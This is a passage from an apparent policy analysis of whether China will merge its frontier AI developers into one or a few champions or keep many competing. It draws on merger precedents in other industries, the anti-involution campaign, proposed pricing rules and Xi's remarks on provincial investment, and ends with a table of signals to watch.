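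Chinese scholars give little support to a crash programme. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di contrasts the American pursuit of superintelligence with a more pragmatic Chinese approach. The subtitle, "Encircling the Cities From the Countryside", refers to Mao Zedong's strategy of winning the villages before attacking the cities. If the leadership agrees, it has little reason to merge China's best laboratories to build one enormous model. According to *American Affairs*, the most influential Chinese view is likewise that AI resembles electricity, so most of the benefit goes to those who find uses for it. The magazine also reports new signs that some officials take superintelligence seriously, and their influence could grow.

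### Mergers in other industries

People who expect Beijing to merge its AI developers often point to the train and telephone industries, where it merged companies. Those who expect competition to continue can point to electric cars. These industries differ in who owns the companies, how quickly products change and who buys them.

| Industry | What happened | Firms before and after | Owners | Main buyers | Product change |
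|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom operators | Ministries announced a restructuring in May 2008 | 6 → 3 | The state | Households and companies | About one network generation a decade |
| Train makers | CSR and CNR merged into CRRC in June 2015 | 2 → 1 | The state | The state railway | Slow |
| Solar manufacturing | MIIT published its first list of approved makers at the end of 2013 | Several hundred → just over 100 on the list | Mostly private | Power companies and foreign customers | New cell designs every few years |
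| Electric cars | Subsidies ended and a price war followed | About 500 (2019) → about 100 (2023) | Private and local state | Households | New models every year |
| Chip design | The Big Fund began to invest in 2014 | 681 (2014) → 3,626 (2024) | Private and state | Electronics companies | New designs every year or two |

CRRC is the best precedent for a single champion. The government had split one train maker into CSR and CNR in 2000 to create competition, but the two then undercut each other for contracts abroad. SASAC controlled both, and the state railway was their main customer, so the government could merge them without persuading a founder or a private investor. Train technology also changes slowly, so a year of reorganisation did little harm. By contrast, founders control DeepSeek and Moonshot, and both companies sell mostly to businesses and individuals. A year without a new model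 would leave either of them behind the frontier.

The telecom restructuring is weaker evidence for a single champion than it first appears. The state owned all six operators and could have concentrated everything in China Mobile, which had far outgrown its rivals, but the ministries announced that they wanted three operators of similar size and strength. A comparable policy for AI would favour Moonshot or Z.ai over DeepSeek whenever DeepSeek got too far ahead. State investors did the reverse in October 2026, when they put billions into the richest startup.

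The electric-car industry resembles AI most. Private companies and local governments built it, products change quickly, and the state is not the main customer. Bloomberg counted roughly 500 electric-car makers in 2019 and about 100 in 2023. The industry minister said in 2021 that there were too many, but the number fell mainly because of bankruptcies, lost subsidies and price competition. The consultancy AlixPartners still counted 129 brands of electric and plug-in cars in 2024, and expected only 15 of them to be financially viable by 2030. Mergers are difficult even among state carmakers. The owners of Dongfeng and Changan began planning a restructuring early in 2025, which most observers took to mean a merger, but they dropped it by June.

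The solar industry shows how little an official list can achieve. Companies missing from MIIT's list lost export tax rebates and other support, so the ministry had leverage. Yet a decade later the industry again had far too many factories. In December 2025, leading makers of polysilicon, the raw material for solar panels, set up a joint company to deal with surplus capacity. Weeks later the market regulator warned the industry against agreeing on output and prices, even though another part of the state wanted fewer factories.

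Chips are the industry closest to AI in strategic importance, and the state spent far more on them. The number of chip design companies rose more than fivefold in the Big Fund's first ten years, according to the yearly count by Wei Shaojun of the Chinese semiconductor association. Manufacturing is much more concentrated, with SMIC leading in processors, YMTC in one kind of memory and CXMT in another. Each makes a different product, so the state could support all three without choosing between them. Frontier AI developers all make roughly the same product, so to copy the chip policy, officials would have to assign them different fields, as the science ministry did with its "national team" in 2017.

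The precedents closest to AI in ownership and pace suggest that competition will reduce the number of developers over several years, with the state intervening late and its different parts often disagreeing. Consolidation could still happen faster in AI, because carmakers did not need Nvidia chips that the NDRC could withhold, and few officials thought a lead in electric cars would bring a lasting military advantage.

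### The campaign against involution

Since 2024, Beijing has campaigned against involution, or *neijuan*, competition that destroys profits without adding value. AI looks like an obvious target, given price cuts of 75 and 99 percent. If officials treated it like an overcrowded heavy industry, they might push weaker developers to merge.

The campaign does encourage mergers. In the first half of 2026 the State Administration for Market Regulation finished reviewing 52 deals in industries with a high risk of involution, which it named as cars, solar power and lithium batteries, according to Beijing News' *市场监管总局全链条治理内卷式竞争* (2026). The regulator presented these reviews as support for companies that want to escape price wars by merging. It also approved, with conditions, Tencent's purchase of the audio platform Ximalaya, so it does not object in principle to a technology giant buying another company.

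But AI models are missing from the campaign's main measures. In September the NDRC and the market regulator issued rules for calculating a company's costs. Officials need this calculation to prove that a company is selling below cost. According to Xinhua's *China moves to curb disorderly low-price competition in key industrial products* (2026), the rules cover key industrial products. Ten days later, according to Global Times' *China's top market regulator to curb 'involution-style' competition* (2026), the regulator's spokesperson, Shu Wei, promised inspections of companies that cut prices maliciously and rules for online platforms. Shu also promised stricter antitrust enforcement, which would make it harder to merge an industry's leaders.

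The campaign has affected AI companies through their other businesses. Beijing News reports that the regulator fined seven shopping and delivery platforms a total of 3.6 billion yuan for letting unlicensed food sellers operate. The seven included Meituan and platforms owned by Alibaba and ByteDance. All three companies train large models, but their importance to Chinese AI did not protect them from the fines, which were unrelated to the price of those models.

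The price war in AI continued. *AI for less* (Jiang, 2026) reported in June that discounts were spreading and that analysts expected further discounts because models were becoming more alike and cheaper to run. Officials may not mind, because cheap models help AI Plus, which aims to put AI agents into most of the economy, whereas cheap solar panels bankrupt factories and annoy foreign governments.

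The new cost rules, which start from a company's own cost of making a specific product, would also produce odd results if applied to AI. Suppose a developer spends 6 billion yuan training a model that processes 3,000 trillion tokens before it becomes obsolete. Training costs 2 yuan per million tokens, and running the model costs perhaps another 1 yuan. A price of 1.50 yuan is above the running cost but only half of the full cost, so officials would have to decide whether to include training.

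If they did, the smallest developers would suffer most. A startup with a tenth of the users would have a training cost of 20 yuan per million tokens, so its legal minimum price would be 21 yuan, while the larger company could charge 3. The rule might still help startups against ByteDance, which can sell its models at a loss and make up the money from advertising. Xinhua notes that when officials cannot calculate a company's own cost, they may use the industry average, with some allowance below it, which would harm startups less. A price rule meant to calm competition could therefore raise or lower the number of lineages, even if nobody in Beijing was aiming for a particular number.

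Mergers would not necessarily end the price cuts either. CKGSB Knowledge's *Anti-Involution, Overcapacity and China’s Domestic Demand Problem* presents the view of Li Wei, a Chinese business-school professor, that weak demand at home is a deeper problem than excess production. Li writes about the economy in general, but the argument fits chatbots. Chinese users seldom pay for them, and would be just as reluctant to pay if mergers left three developers instead of seven.

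### Xi's question about the provinces

In July 2025, Xi complained at a meeting on urban development that new local projects always involved the same few things, namely AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" he asked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025), which quotes the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. Free Malaysia Today's *Xi questions local officials on EV, AI plans in rare rebuke* (2025) adds its own explanation that regions create overcapacity and delay consolidation when they crowd into the same industries.

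Xi's audience and the rest of the speech suggest that he was thinking of wasteful local projects. According to the Financial Times, cited in Engadget's *Xi Jinping warns against China's overinvestment in EVs and AI*, he went on to criticise officials who push hasty development and leave before the consequences arrive. He wanted local leaders to be judged on more than growth and the number of big projects. A half-empty data centre in a poor province fits that criticism, but DeepSeek does not.

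Following his advice would barely change the number of frontier developers. The seven leading ones are all headquartered in Beijing, Hangzhou or Shenzhen, and the borderline cases, MiniMax and Meituan, are in Shanghai and Beijing. If twenty other provinces gave up on AI, China would lose many small models, some subsidised data centres and perhaps a few application companies. The frontier developers might benefit, because chips and engineers would be easier to find.

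Later policy fits this narrower meaning. NDRC official Zhang Kailin said in summer 2026 that regions should adapt AI Plus to local conditions and set priorities according to their advantages. American Affairs finds that some inland provinces already concentrate on land, electricity and data centres, while the coast trains models. This divides labour between places but does not determine how many companies compete in Beijing or Hangzhou. The central government also weakens its own message with a fund that requires provinces to match its money, which gives each of them a reason to invest in AI.

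Xi's remark could still speed up consolidation. If provincial leaders stop rescuing local AI companies, weak developers will close or sell themselves sooner. StepFun would be vulnerable if Shanghai followed the advice. But Shanghai is an obvious place for an AI industry, so its officials could argue that Xi meant other provinces.

### Why the same facts fit different aims

Most state measures would be useful to Beijing however many developers it wanted. A government would buy shares in DeepSeek whether it planned to merge every developer into it, support five startups or earn a profit. Officials would ration imported Nvidia chips under any of these aims, because they want developers to use Chinese ones. Travel approvals and export registration protect technology whether it is held by one laboratory or twenty.

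A single measure can prove little, as a made-up calculation shows. The calculation starts with equal chances that Beijing wants one developer, a few or many. It assumes that a state fund would buy into DeepSeek with a probability of 90 percent if Beijing wanted one, 80 percent if it wanted a few and 60 percent if it wanted many. News of the purchase then raises the chance of a single champion only from 33 to 39 percent. Further news that China Mobile has invested in both DeepSeek and Moonshot lowers that chance to about 8 percent, if the probability of those investments was 10 percent under the first aim, 80 percent under the second and 60 percent under the third. The second fact is much more informative because a government that wanted one winner would probably not have backed both companies.

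The facts worth watching are therefore those that one aim makes likely and another makes unlikely.

| Possible event | Aim it would support |
|---|---|
| Senior researchers from several rivals move to one company or secure site within a few months | One project |
| The NDRC directs most new advanced chips to one developer and refuses its closest rivals | One project |
| Top leaders publicly justify a national computing programme by the need to build AGI | One project, if a single operator runs it |
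| The same three to five developers get chips, state cloud capacity and money every year, while an equally good outsider gets none | A select few |
| The market regulator blocks a merger of two leading developers to preserve competition | Many under supervision |
| A newcomer without state investors obtains chips and reaches the frontier | Many, with or without a plan |
| Provinces keep financing their own developers after a clear central order to stop | No effective central plan |

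The third event resembles a condition in Manifold's *CCP AGI‑Pilled by 2027?*, a market on whether China's leaders will come to treat AGI as decisive. Its rules exclude ordinary AI funds, chip subsidies and industrial parks unless the official description names AGI as a core reason. By that standard, the existence of the National AI Industry Investment Fund does not by itself show that China is racing to AGI. A crash programme might also stay secret, but it would be hard to hide the departure of several hundred well-known researchers from chatbot companies.

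It will be harder to tell whether Beijing wants a select few or a supervised plurality, because the two differ in how officials treat companies outside the favoured group, and the NDRC publishes neither its chip approvals nor its refusals. The newcomers that The Information describes offer a test. Xiaomi and Meituan were already large and well connected when they started to train models. The game developer miHoYo has money but less political standing. If miHoYo builds a competitive model and can buy the chips for the next one, entry is still open to companies that Beijing never selected.
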